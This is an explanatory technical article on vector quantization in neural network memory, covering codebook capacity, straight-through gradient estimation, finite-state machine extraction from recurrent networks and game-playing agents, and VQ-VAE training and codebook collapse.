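# Vector quantization in neural memory: how finite codebooks affect what networks store, and how far they can be read and controlled

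## What a codebook does to a network's memory

Vector quantization replaces a vector, which is a list of real numbers, with the nearest entry in a finite list of vectors. The codebook is this finite list, and each entry, identified by its index, is a code. Engineers developed the method to compress speech and images. Machine-learning researchers now also put codebooks inside or beside neural networks to turn the vectors a network computes into symbols from a known list. A program can count, log, swap or delete these symbols, which is much harder to do meaningfully with raw vectors. However, a network that stores a code in place of a vector keeps only the information that the code's index can express.

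### Where a network keeps information

A neural network turns its input into a vector and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the vector by learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The vectors between input and output are called hidden vectors, or activations. Neural memory means any vectors that a network stores and reads later. It takes four forms.

One kind of memory is the state of a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and computes each new state from the old state and the new element. If the network will later need information from the beginning of the sequence, the state has to retain it through every update until then.

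Another is the key-value store, a table of paired vectors. To read from it, the network produces a query vector, compares it with all the keys, and gets back the values whose keys match best.

The attention cache works on the same principle inside a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector. In every layer, an operation called attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It scores the query against the keys of the tokens so far and returns a weighted average of their values. The software running the model caches these keys and values to avoid recomputing them for each new token, so the cache grows with the text.

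The last form of memory is the activations that one layer passes to the next, which in a transformer make up the residual stream. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a paper on how language models represent causal direction, gives the standard description. A layer that receives the vector h first computes u = h + Attn(h), then passes on u + MLP(u), where the MLP is a small feedforward network that works on each token separately. The stream is the running sum of what all the layers add. Applying a codebook to one of those additions leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

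### The nearest-code rule

A quantizer takes a vector z and a codebook e₁, …, e_K and outputs

q(z) = eₖ, where k is the index j that minimizes ‖z − eⱼ‖².

The squared distance ‖z − eⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. The points that map to the same code form that code's cell, and the cells fill the space without overlapping. The quantization error is the difference z − q(z), in the notation of *DiVeQ* (2025) and most other work, and its squared length is the usual measure of the loss from replacing z with q(z).

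An example codebook has four codes in two dimensions: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The table gives the squared distance from each of four inputs to each code.

| Input | to (0, 0) | to (1, 0) | to (0, 1) | to (1, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 0.65 | (1, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.73 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.53 | (1, 0) |
| (0.49, 0.2) | 0.2801 | 0.3001 | 0.8801 | 0.9001 | (0, 0) |
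| (0.51, 0.2) | 0.3001 | 0.2801 | 0.9001 | 0.8801 | (1, 0) |

The input (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.05. If noise shifts the input to (0.8, 0.3), the output is still (1, 0), so quantization has removed the noise. Quantization can also magnify small differences. The inputs in the last two rows are 0.02 apart, on either side of the boundary where the first coordinate equals 0.5, but their outputs are 1 apart, which is fifty times as far.

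How much noise an input can tolerate before its code changes depends on its distance from the nearest boundary. The boundary between two codes eᵢ and eⱼ lies halfway between them, and a point z in the cell of eᵢ is (‖z − eⱼ‖² − ‖z − eᵢ‖²) / (2‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖) away from it. For (0.9, 0.2), the nearest boundary is with (1, 1), at a distance of (0.65 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.3, so any disturbance shorter than 0.3 leaves the output unchanged. For (0.51, 0.2), the margin is only 0.01. Both inputs produce the output (1, 0), so the margin can't be recovered from the output. An attacker can exploit small margins by pushing inputs across boundaries.

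In a recurrent network with a continuous state, small errors can build up from one update to the next. If the network quantizes its whole state at each step, quantization removes any error that leaves the state in the same cell, the region that maps to a single codebook entry. An error that moves the state into another cell selects a different entry, and the network continues from that entry.

Telephone engineers used quantization to remove noise long before anyone trained a deep network. Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, a history of the field, describe how engineers rounded each sample of a signal to one of, typically, 64 levels before transmission. The receiver could then work out the intended level so reliably that the total error fell, even though the rounding itself added some. Using fewer levels made the receiver's decision easier but increased the rounding error. Robert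 Gray's 1984 survey of vector quantization in *IEEE ASSP Magazine* explains that, by Claude Shannon's theory, coding whole vectors can always beat coding their numbers one by one, even when the numbers are independent. The theory didn't show how to build a codebook. Linde, Buzo and Gray (1980), in *An Algorithm for Vector Quantizer Design*, provided a method by extending one that Stuart Lloyd had proposed in 1957. Their algorithm assigns each training vector to its nearest code, moves each code to the center of the vectors it received, and repeats until the average error stops falling noticeably. The result may be only a local optimum, but they used it to cut the output of a speech coder from 6,000 to 1,400 bits per second with only a slight loss of quality in informal listening tests. Three years later, Rabiner, Sondhi and Levinson (1983), in *Note on the Properties of a Vector Quantizer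 for LPC Coefficients*, still described it as the only method in use for deriving codebooks of this kind for speech.

### How much a code can hold

Identifying one of K codes takes log₂ K bits, so the four-code example passes on 2 bits per vector. Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* that this number doesn't depend on the length of the vectors. With 512 codes, a quantizer transmits 9 bits per vector whether each code has two coordinates or two thousand. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) brought codebooks into deep learning with a model called the VQ-VAE. In one experiment, the researchers compressed a whole frame from a 3D game environment into three codes, each from its own codebook of 512, for a total of 27 bits. The reconstructions kept much of the room layout and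 the general look of the textures, but lost the exact pixels.

In general, C codebooks of K codes each hold C·log₂ K bits, so three codebooks of 512 hold 27 bits. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of codes the network has to store. Eight codebooks of 256 codes require 2,048 stored codes and offer 2⁶⁴ combinations, or 64 bits. The four-code example can also be written this way, as two codebooks, one per coordinate, that each contain the numbers 0 and 1.

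The same arithmetic applies to a memory with many slots. In *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) give the budget for T stored codes as T·log₂ K bits, so doubling the number of slots adds as many bits as squaring the codebook size K. Two quantizers with the same budget can still have different errors. A set of small codebooks, one for each part of the vector, can only represent points on a grid. A single codebook with as many codes as the grid has points could place them anywhere, including on the grid, so its best possible error is never higher, but a codebook with 2⁶⁴ codes would be too large to store. Comparisons of error also need a common scale, because doubling every coordinate of the inputs and codes in the example raises the squared error from 0.05 to 0.20 without changing which code the quantizer picks.

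Each selection from a codebook of K codes can carry at most log₂ K bits. Networks often stay far below this limit, in the worst case because they never select most of the codes (codebook collapse). Łańcucki and colleagues measured the effect in a speech recognizer with a codebook in the middle, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of codes in effective use. At a perplexity of 16, or about 4 bits per step, the recognizer got 16.9% of phonemes wrong. With better codebook training, perplexity rose to 574, or about 9 bits, and the error rate fell to 9.8%. The same network without a codebook had an error rate of 11.6%.

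So the codebook did worse than no codebook when it was poorly used, and better when it was well used. In *Vector Quantization-Based Regularization for Autoencoders*, Wu and Flierl (2020) explain why a limit might help autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The layers after the quantizer can receive only as many different vectors as there are codes, so the layers before it do best to give similar inputs the same code. That discourages arbitrary encodings that memorize the data. The same limit also caps the number of different reconstructions, which hurts when the data are varied. The speech result probably overstates the codebook's benefit somewhat, because Łańcucki and colleagues switched off all other regularization, which a small set of recordings like theirs would normally need.

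Recurrent networks can also leave capacity unused at time steps where they need it. In *Compression Through Time*, Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026) studied LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, with every unit of the hidden state rounded to −1 or +1. With d units there are 2ᵈ possible states, so ten units give 1,024 states, or 10 bits. The networks were trained to classify sequences, which takes little more than one state per class at the last step, and training pushed them toward that number. Because the same weights operate at every step, the variety of states also shrank at earlier steps, where the networks still needed their memory. When the researchers added an input that marked the end of the sequence, most of the shrinkage stayed within the marked steps. Training also converged sooner, after an average of 53 passes through the data instead of 97, though there were only five runs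 per condition and the results varied widely.

Across four datasets and two network sizes, runs with more varied states tended to be more accurate. The correlation was positive in all eight cases, statistically significant in five, and never above 0.45. This moderately supports the view that losing capacity makes small networks less accurate. Kopp and colleagues expect that compression could still help a network with capacity to spare.

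The codebook in these networks limits what the next layer receives at each step to 10 bits. It doesn't put that limit on what the whole network remembers, because an LSTM also carries a second vector from step to step, and here that vector stayed continuous.

### Training through a step function

Networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, calculus gives the direction in which each internal number should move to lower the loss, and the training program takes a small step in that direction. Under the nearest-code rule, a small enough change to an input inside a cell doesn't change the output, so the derivative there is zero. For example, (0.9, 0.2) still maps to (1, 0) after a small change in any direction. On a boundary the output jumps, so there is no derivative. The layers before the quantizer therefore get no training signal through it.

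The usual way round this is the straight-through estimator. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named it and credited the idea to lectures by Geoffrey Hinton. They had in mind neurons that output 0 or 1 at random; for a quantizer the trick is to use the real rule when computing the output and to pretend, when computing gradients, that the quantizer did nothing. In code, as *DiVeQ* writes it, the output is

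z + sg[q(z) − z],

where sg, for "stop gradient", marks a quantity that the program treats as a constant. Numerically the two z's cancel and q(z) remains. In the gradient the bracket drops out and the derivative with respect to z is 1.

Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the output and (0, 0), and the input is (0.9, 0.2). The output is (1, 0), the loss is 1, and the gradient at the output is (2, 0). The estimator copies this gradient back to the input. With a step size of 0.15, the first step moves the input to (0.6, 0.2), which is still in the same cell, so the loss does not change. The second step moves it to (0.3, 0.2), the output switches to (0, 0), and the loss drops to zero. When a network learns through a quantizer, the loss tends to stay flat for a while and then change abruptly.

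The copied gradient is an approximation. Without the quantizer, the gradient at (0.9, 0.2) would have been (1.8, 0.4). The squared length of the difference between the two gradients is 0.20, which for this loss is four times the squared quantization error. Fang and colleagues show that for smooth losses in general, the squared difference shrinks at least in proportion to the squared error, so a codebook that fits its inputs closely also gives better training signals. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, object that every point in a cell receives the same gradient, whether it lies on the code or at the boundary. They propose rotating the gradient according to the point's position. The copied gradient also may not lead a point to the best code. Kopp and colleagues give examples in which it moves the point across a boundary and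 farther from that code. Because the gradient is copied straight from the quantizer's output to its input, it does not update the codes, which need a separate training rule.

### In the path or beside it

Researchers attach codebooks to networks in two ways, and claims about control depend on which one they used. A discrete bottleneck is a quantizer in the network's path, so later computation on that path receives only codes. A read-out codebook is outside the network and describes the activations of a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change.

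In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) built bottlenecks into language models by replacing the output of attention heads or MLPs with a sum of a few codes, then retraining the model to work with the result. Because the model computes with the codes, swapping a code changes what the model does. In a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial state machine, replacing the codes for one state with those for another shifted the predictions almost entirely to the new state. However, swapping codes directly changes only what passes through the quantizer. They placed the codebooks just before the addition to the residual stream and did not quantize the stream itself. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLPs still add continuous vectors to the stream.

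*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) makes the most direct case for bottlenecks. Its bottleneck layer gives the MLP only a sparse code of learned features, so any feature the MLP acts on must appear in that code. The paper compares this layer with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a trained model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Flipping the model's answer took fewer edits with the bottleneck than with sparse autoencoders on all three circuits tested, although the advantage was small on one. The argument here too concerns only the MLP's input and does not extend to attention.

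A read-out codebook describes a model's activations without changing how the model behaves. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), an encoder takes activations from one layer of a frozen language model, a quantizer assigns each to a code, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original activation. The tokens that share a code serve as a description of a concept. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) also uses codes as candidate concepts. This approach takes less compute than retraining a model, but the resulting descriptions can include things that the network never uses.

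Some evidence supports that worry. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), simple classifiers could read several quantities, such as nesting depth, from the activations of small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets. The experimenters then removed the directions that carried some of these quantities, and for another they cut the attention link that supplied it. How easily a classifier could read a quantity was a poor guide to whether the network relied on it. Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited in the parity-bottleneck paper, reported that these autoencoders get similar interpretability scores whether the transformers they are trained on have random or trained weights.

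A read-out codebook cannot simply be inserted into a network's computation path. When Tamkin and colleagues trained codebooks only to reconstruct the activations of a model with fixed weights, the resulting model performed much worse than one retrained together with its codebooks. Editing an entry in a read-out codebook does not change the model's output until someone decodes the edited code and writes the vector back into the network, which also adds the quantization error.

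## Recurrent networks with a finite set of states, 1991 to 2022

The first neural memories that researchers quantized were the states of recurrent networks. These networks learned small artificial languages, for which a correct memory needs only a few states. The researchers knew the correct states, so they could compare the network's memory with them.

### Finite-state machines and drifting states

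A finite-state machine reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. The machine accepts the string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. The machine below accepts strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row.

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
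|---|---|---|---|
| A: no 0 just before | B | A | accept |
| B: one 0 just before | C | A | accept |
| C: two 0s just before | D | A | accept |
| D: 000 has occurred | D | D | reject |

The machine starts in state A, moves through B, A, B and C as it reads 0100, and accepts the string. Another 0 would move it to D, where it would stay. Its only memory is its current state, one of four, which takes 2 bits however long the string gets. The language it accepts is the fourth of seven that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. The Tomita languages became the standard test for the methods below.

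To track which letters can come next in a string from a finite-state grammar, a recurrent network has to keep the grammar's current state in its hidden vector. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, looked for this state in a network with three hidden units that predicted the next letter of strings from a small grammar. After 60,000 training strings, the network accepted all 20,000 grammatical test strings. Out of 130,000 random strings, it accepted only the 260 that were grammatical. Its hidden vectors formed clusters that matched the grammar's states, but vectors within a cluster still differed slightly depending on the preceding letters, hence "graded" in the title.

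Three units were barely enough, and some three-unit networks confused two of the grammar's states because they gave them almost the same vector. These two states allow the same next letters but lead to different letters later. A network with 15 units had more capacity than it needed and split most of the states into several equivalent clusters.

Small differences within a cluster matter if they grow. The 1991 network handled strings of about a hundred letters, but other networks did worse. In the 1993 conference paper *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth trained networks with four or five hidden units on four of the Tomita languages, using strings of at most 10 to 20 symbols. The hidden vectors moved cleanly between clusters on strings not much longer than these, but on longer strings they drifted out of the clusters, the clusters began to merge, and accuracy dropped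 substantially. This happened in 14 of 15 trained networks. The journal version, *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993), describes the network as gradually forgetting where its states are.

### Two remedies from 1993

Zeng and colleagues fixed the possible states in advance. At each step, their network computes a value between 0 and 1 for every hidden unit, using one set of weights if the input symbol is 0 and another if it is 1. It then replaces every value of at least 0.5 with 0.8 and every lower value with 0.2, and passes only the new values to the next step. For example, the vector (0.71, 0.35, 0.55, 0.10) becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2). This rounding moves the state to the nearest corner of a hypercube. With four units, the hypercube has 16 corners, which form a codebook of 16 codes that requires no learning.

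Adding the thresholds after training did not work. In one example, accuracy fell from 100% to 85% even on the training strings, because the clusters had not formed around the corners. The thresholds therefore had to be present during training. The researchers computed the gradient through them using the slope of the underlying smooth function. This is essentially the straight-through estimator, which got its name twenty years later.

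Training took about 30% more passes through the data than for the continuous networks, but the finished network is a finite-state machine, and reading out its transition table requires no clustering. On the language of strings without 000, the network used six corners. A standard algorithm then merged states that accept exactly the same continuations, which left the correct four-state machine. The states cannot drift, because each step starts from an exact corner. The network's accuracy on long strings still depends on whether it learned the right machine, which it did in these experiments.

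Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, objected that rigid thresholds leave gradient descent with only heuristics to follow. Their alternative, DOLCE, learns where the states are while the network trains. It treats each hidden vector h as one of a finite set of true states c₁, …, c_T plus random noise. From the distance between h and each cᵢ, the spread σᵢ of the noise around cᵢ and how common that state is overall (qᵢ), it computes the probability that cᵢ is the true state:

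p(i | h) ∝ qᵢ σᵢ^(−H) exp(−‖h − cᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²), where H is the number of hidden units.

The network then continues from the average of the cᵢ, weighted by these probabilities. The average changes smoothly with h, so ordinary gradients exist. DOLCE shrinks σ as the training error shrinks, which brings the average closer to a single state. Suppose there are two equally common states at 0 and 1 on a line, and h is 0.4. With σ² = 0.5 the output is 0.45, slightly farther from the nearer state than h was. With σ² = 0.05 it is 0.12, and with σ² = 0.01 it is 0.00005, which is practically the state at 0. Training starts with more states than the task should need, and a penalty on the entropy of the qᵢ removes the extra ones.

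Das and Mozer compared DOLCE with three other networks on all seven Tomita languages: one with no clustering, one clustered after training, and one with rigid thresholds like Zeng's. They trained each network on 50 to 150 strings with a maximum length of 5 to 10 symbols, tested it on 3,000 new strings, and averaged the results over ten runs. DOLCE made the fewest errors. This is decent evidence that it helps to learn the states jointly with the network, although Das and Mozer implemented the rigid version themselves and replaced runs that failed to converge. They did not report the length of the test strings, so the comparison measures generalization to new strings more than resistance to drift.

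### Learned centroids, and memory that moves elsewhere

A similar idea returned a quarter of a century later in Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, and in an extended version, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*. At each step an ordinary recurrent cell produces a vector u. The network compares u with k learned vectors, the centroids s₁, …, s_k, and computes

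αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ / τ), and then the new state h = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ.

The temperature τ controls how sharply the network chooses among centroids. Wang and Niepert prove that as τ approaches zero, one αᵢ approaches 1 and a network with no other memory becomes a finite-state machine. In practice they left τ at 1, where h can in principle be any blend of centroids.

On the Tomita languages, each blend consisted almost entirely of one centroid. Wang and Niepert used the five languages that an ordinary network of the same kind could learn within an hour. They gave the regularized network 50 centroids, but for each language it used only as many as there are states in the smallest correct machine. The extracted machine was correct for all five languages.

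Wang and Niepert also tested their method on the language of balanced parentheses, which can be nested to any depth. No finite-state machine can recognize this language, because it would need a new state for each further level. They applied the centroids to the hidden state of an LSTM and left its second vector, the cell state, continuous. They trained on nesting depths up to 5 and tested on depths of 10 to 20. The ordinary LSTM got 33.4% of strings wrong and the regularized one 25.5%. A regularized LSTM with "peephole" connections, which let the network use the cell state when it updates its memory, got 0.1% wrong. With about a twentieth of the training data, its error was 18.9%.

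That comparison leaves out an ordinary LSTM with peepholes, so it can't separate the effect of the centroids from that of the peepholes. A test on palindromes of up to 100 letters includes that baseline. The error rate was 31.2% for the plain LSTM, 28.4% with peepholes alone, 28.0% with centroids alone, and 10.5% with both. In plots of the vectors for one parenthesis string, the regularized network's hidden state only switched between two values, "accept" and "reject", and the cell state held the nesting depth. So the restriction worked partly by pushing the count into the cell state, which had no codebook, and the centroids alone would not reveal how the network solves the task.

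On real data, networks that could blend centroids, and so stay between states, made fewer errors than networks pushed to choose just one. On movie reviews, the blended version with peepholes misclassified 9.2%, compared with 10.3% for the same LSTM without centroids. When Wang and colleagues replaced the blend with either of two nearly hard choices of a single centroid, the error rose to 11.0% and 11.1%. On handwritten digits fed in pixel by pixel, the blend had an error of 0.8%, and the nearly hard choices had errors of 4.1% and 6.7%.

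### Discrete states without a quantizer

Recurrent networks can develop discrete states without having them built in. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained simple recurrent networks with 20 units while adding random noise to each unit's input. Each unit applies the tanh function, which is steep around zero and almost flat far from it. In the steep region, noise in the input changes the output a lot. Training therefore pushes the units in use into the flat regions, where the output stays close to −1 or +1 despite the noise. A penalty on the weights makes the other units inactive. Oliva and Lago-Fernández scaled the noise by each unit's last activity so that it doesn't reactivate them.

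On the third Tomita language, four of the 20 units stayed active and the states formed eight tight clusters, which reduced to the five states of the smallest correct machine. The training strings had no more than 100 symbols, but the networks stayed at 100% accuracy on strings of a million symbols. An ordinary LSTM began to fail at around 300,000. When the state was pushed away from its cluster, it returned to the correct one within a few steps. The network's own dynamics corrected the error gradually, whereas a quantizer would remove a small error in one step.

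These results partly answer an old objection to extracting finite-state machines from networks. Oliva and Lago-Fernández recount that critics, going back to a 1993 paper by Kolen, argued that the "states" were artifacts of how researchers divided a continuous space. In the noise-trained networks, the clusters exist before researchers divide the space.

Networks may form a finite set of states even without noise. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a 100-unit network on every string up to length 10 to determine whether the number of 1s so far is odd, which requires a two-state machine. At first the network had a separate hidden vector for each string. Around the time the training error reached zero, the vectors began to merge, until only finitely many were left and the network became accurate on strings of length 10,000. Van Rossem and Saxe argue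 that the vectors merge because the output depends smoothly on the hidden vector. On their account, if two strings require the same outputs from then on and the network already handles one of them correctly, moving the other's vector toward that string's vector lowers the loss.

In their analysis, the merging requires enough training data and small initial weights. Zeng's networks were trained on only 100 to 300 strings, which may be why their clusters didn't remain stable, though nobody has tested this directly. A quantizer seems most useful when data are scarce or when someone needs a guarantee that the states are discrete.

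### From a trained game player to a Moore machine

The methods so far shape a network during training. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) started with agents that were already trained, including players of six Atari games. They aimed to derive a Moore machine, a finite-state machine with an output attached to each state. Here the output is the agent's next action.

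First they ran the trained agent and recorded its hidden states and the features it computed from each screen. They then trained two autoencoders, one on the states and one on the features. The middle layer of each autoencoder rounded every unit to −1, 0 or 1, and they trained it with the straight-through estimator. Because tanh rarely settles near 0, they replaced it with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat there. They inserted both autoencoders into the agent, so that every state and feature vector passed through a rounded code. If the agent then played worse, they fine-tuned it to reproduce the original agent's action probabilities. Finally they ran the modified agent, listed every code that occurred, tabulated the transitions and merged equivalent states.

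With 64 units of three levels each, the state code could hold about 101 bits. The Pong player used about 380 different states, which take less than 9 bits to encode. The table shows results for four bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Original score | Score with codes, after any fine-tuning | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
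| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The quantized agent lost little or no score in four games. In Breakout it lost about half its score, and before fine-tuning the score had dropped to between 25 and 85. The main cause was that the agent didn't press "fire", which the player must do to continue after clearing the first board, so it sat there until time ran out. The autoencoders had been fitted to reduce average error over recorded play, and rare situations contribute little to that average. Anyone who quantizes a working system should expect this kind of failure, because a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the system will still handle rare but important cases.

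Koul and colleagues also tested the method on the seven Tomita languages, for which the smallest correct machines are known. For six of them, at least one bottleneck size gave the smallest correct machine, with 13 to 316 states before merging and 2 to 5 after. A bottleneck that was too small could prevent this. On the fifth language, 16 units led to the correct four states, while 8 units left 115 states and 96% accuracy. For the sixth language, which needs three states, the machines had 11 or 12. The original network was only 99% accurate on that language, so some of the extra states may reproduce its mistakes.

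### What an extracted machine explains

The small Atari machines seemed to show how each agent used its memory. In Pong, each observation always led to the same state, whatever the previous state was, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent reacts to the screen and needs no memory. In Bowling there was only one observation symbol, which means the agent plays a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what is on the screen.

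Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, came to doubt how much the merged machines explain. Merging preserves the actions but not necessarily the meaning of the states, and they found single states that covered game situations people would consider quite different. They therefore returned to the large, unmerged machines and simplified only their diagrams, for example by collapsing an unbranched chain of states into one arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent sees. One Pong machine had a single decision point, which sent the agent into one of several loops depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

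To test whether decisions based on the screen affected the score, researchers removed branches one at a time, sent the agent down the most common branch instead, and kept each change if the score did not drop. They could remove every decision in all seven Atari games. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. The agents' behavior did depend on the screen, but they could have played just as well without seeing it.

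In Pong, the merged machine scores 21 using only observations, and the pruned machine gets the same score using only memory. Both explanations can be right, though they look contradictory, because these games were deterministic. The same moves always produce the same screens, so the screen and the position in a memorized sequence carry much the same information. An extracted machine shows one way to produce the behavior under the recorded conditions. Finding out which parts the behavior needs takes an intervention, such as pruning, and even then the answer holds only for those conditions.

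The method did better on control tasks with some randomness. For balancing a pole on a cart, pruning left a machine with four states and two meaningful decisions, which earned a perfect score of 500. It essentially pushed left or right depending on how the pole was moving. Machines for a simulated moon landing were much harder to simplify. One kept 184 of its 195 decision points, too many for a concise description. In randomized Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states, so there was little common structure to interpret. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either the quantization was inadequate or the agents had actually stored many separate move sequences.

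A high score is thus weak evidence that an agent tracks its situation. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), agents steer a hidden finite-state machine whose true state the experimenters know at every step, which lets them measure reward and knowledge of the state separately. The relation between the two depends partly on how much the observations reveal.

Other extraction methods don't use hidden vectors. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) builds a table of a network's outputs for chosen strings and treats two prefixes as the same state if the outputs agree for every suffix tried. This avoids having to divide up the hidden space, but it gives no code inside the network that someone could edit.

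An extracted machine can be useful even if it explains little, because software can check it exhaustively. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent agent for a planning problem with hidden information, extract a finite-state controller that imitates it, and compute the controller's exact expected reward from a full model of the environment. On problems with large state spaces, their method outperformed the leading planners. The guarantee applies only to the controller, so it is useful only if the controller is deployed instead of the original network.

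## How networks learn a codebook, 2017 to 2026

The recurrent networks in the previous section needed only a few states, and researchers could often fix the codes in advance. Images and speech need hundreds or thousands of codes, and nobody knows beforehand where to put them, so the network has to learn the codebook along with its other parameters. The VQ-VAE of van den Oord and colleagues made this practical in 2017. Much of the later work addresses its main weakness, codebook collapse.

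### The VQ-VAE and its three losses

A VQ-VAE is an autoencoder with a quantizer in the middle. In one experiment, the encoder turned a color photograph of 128 by 128 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 vectors. The quantizer replaced each vector with the nearest of 512 codes, and the decoder rebuilt the photograph from the resulting 1,024 codes. The indices of these codes take up 9,216 bits, about 43 times fewer than the pixels, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

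Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

L = −log p(x | e) + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here x is the input, z is the encoder's output, e is the code the quantizer selects for it, and sg again marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. Each of the three terms updates different parameters. The first is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder gives the original input a high probability. The second is the codebook loss, and the third is the commitment loss.

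| Loss term | Encoder | Codes | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | moves, by the straight-through estimator | no change | moves |
| Codebook | no change | selected code moves toward z | no change |
| Commitment | moves z toward the selected code | no change | no change |

The last two terms have the same value apart from the factor β, but each holds a different side constant. If z is (0.9, 0.2), the selected code is (1, 0) and the step size is 0.1, the codebook loss moves the code to (0.98, 0.04). The commitment loss, with β at 0.25, pushes z toward (0.905, 0.19). The other codes do not move.

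The codebook loss is necessary because the codes receive no reconstruction gradient through the straight-through estimator. The commitment loss keeps the encoder's outputs from growing without limit when the codes learn more slowly than the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues weighted the commitment loss by β = 0.25 throughout and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave similar results.

Their appendix describes an alternative to the codebook loss that many later models use. For each code, the program keeps a running count N of the vectors that select it and a running sum m of those vectors. After a batch in which n vectors select the code, it computes

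N ← γN + (1 − γ)n,  m ← γm + (1 − γ)(sum of the n vectors),  e ← m / N.

A code at (1, 0) with N = 10 has m = (10, 0). If γ is 0.99 and 20 vectors with an average of (0.8, 0.2) select the code, N becomes 9.9 + 0.2 = 10.1 and m becomes (9.9 + 0.16, 0.04) = (10.06, 0.04). The code moves to about (0.996, 0.004), which is 2% of the way to the average. With 10 vectors it would move 1% of the way. With none, N and m shrink by the same factor, so the code doesn't move. Łańcucki and colleagues proved that, if the counts stay constant, this rule is the ordinary codebook loss with a different learning rate. When the counts change, codes move faster if their use is rising and slower if it is falling.

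### What the 2017 paper showed

Van den Oord and colleagues wanted discrete representations that keep the important features of the data and are useful for other tasks. Earlier models with discrete middle layers had performed worse than continuous ones. On small color photographs, their VQ-VAE needed at most 4.67 bits per color value to describe an image, compared with 4.51 for a continuous variational autoencoder, the probabilistic model it adapts, and 5.14 for VIMCO, an earlier discrete method. Variational autoencoders can undergo posterior collapse, in which a powerful decoder learns to ignore the middle layer. The VQ-VAE avoided this, even with only three codes per image.

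The speech experiments came closest to giving codes a meaning. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model with 128 codes on raw recordings, without transcripts, and then labeled each code with the phoneme that most often accompanied it. The labels were right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes. In another experiment, the researchers gave the decoder the codes from one speaker and the identity of another, and it produced the same words in the second voice. The codes evidently carried much of the phonetic content, but the researchers did not claim that people could read individual codes. That became a goal only in later work.

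They also tried training with a soft blend of codes that gradually hardens into a single choice. The decoder learned to recover the continuous vector from the blend, so no real quantization took place. A network can carry extra information in the blend's weights, as the recurrent networks with blended centroids could.

### Why codes fall out of use

Each training step updates only the selected codes, but it also changes the encoder, which moves the encoder's outputs for all inputs, including those not in the batch. A code that isn't selected for a while stays where it is as these outputs move away from it.

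A code can fall out of use after a single shift in the encoder's outputs. Suppose three codes lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the outputs cluster at the same three points. The encoder then changes, and the clusters move to 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6. The first cluster is now nearest to the code at 1, and the other two are nearest to the code at 2. The codebook loss pulls these two codes toward 0.6 and 2.1, the averages of the vectors that select them. No vector selects the code at 0, and this becomes less likely to change as the other two codes fit the outputs better.

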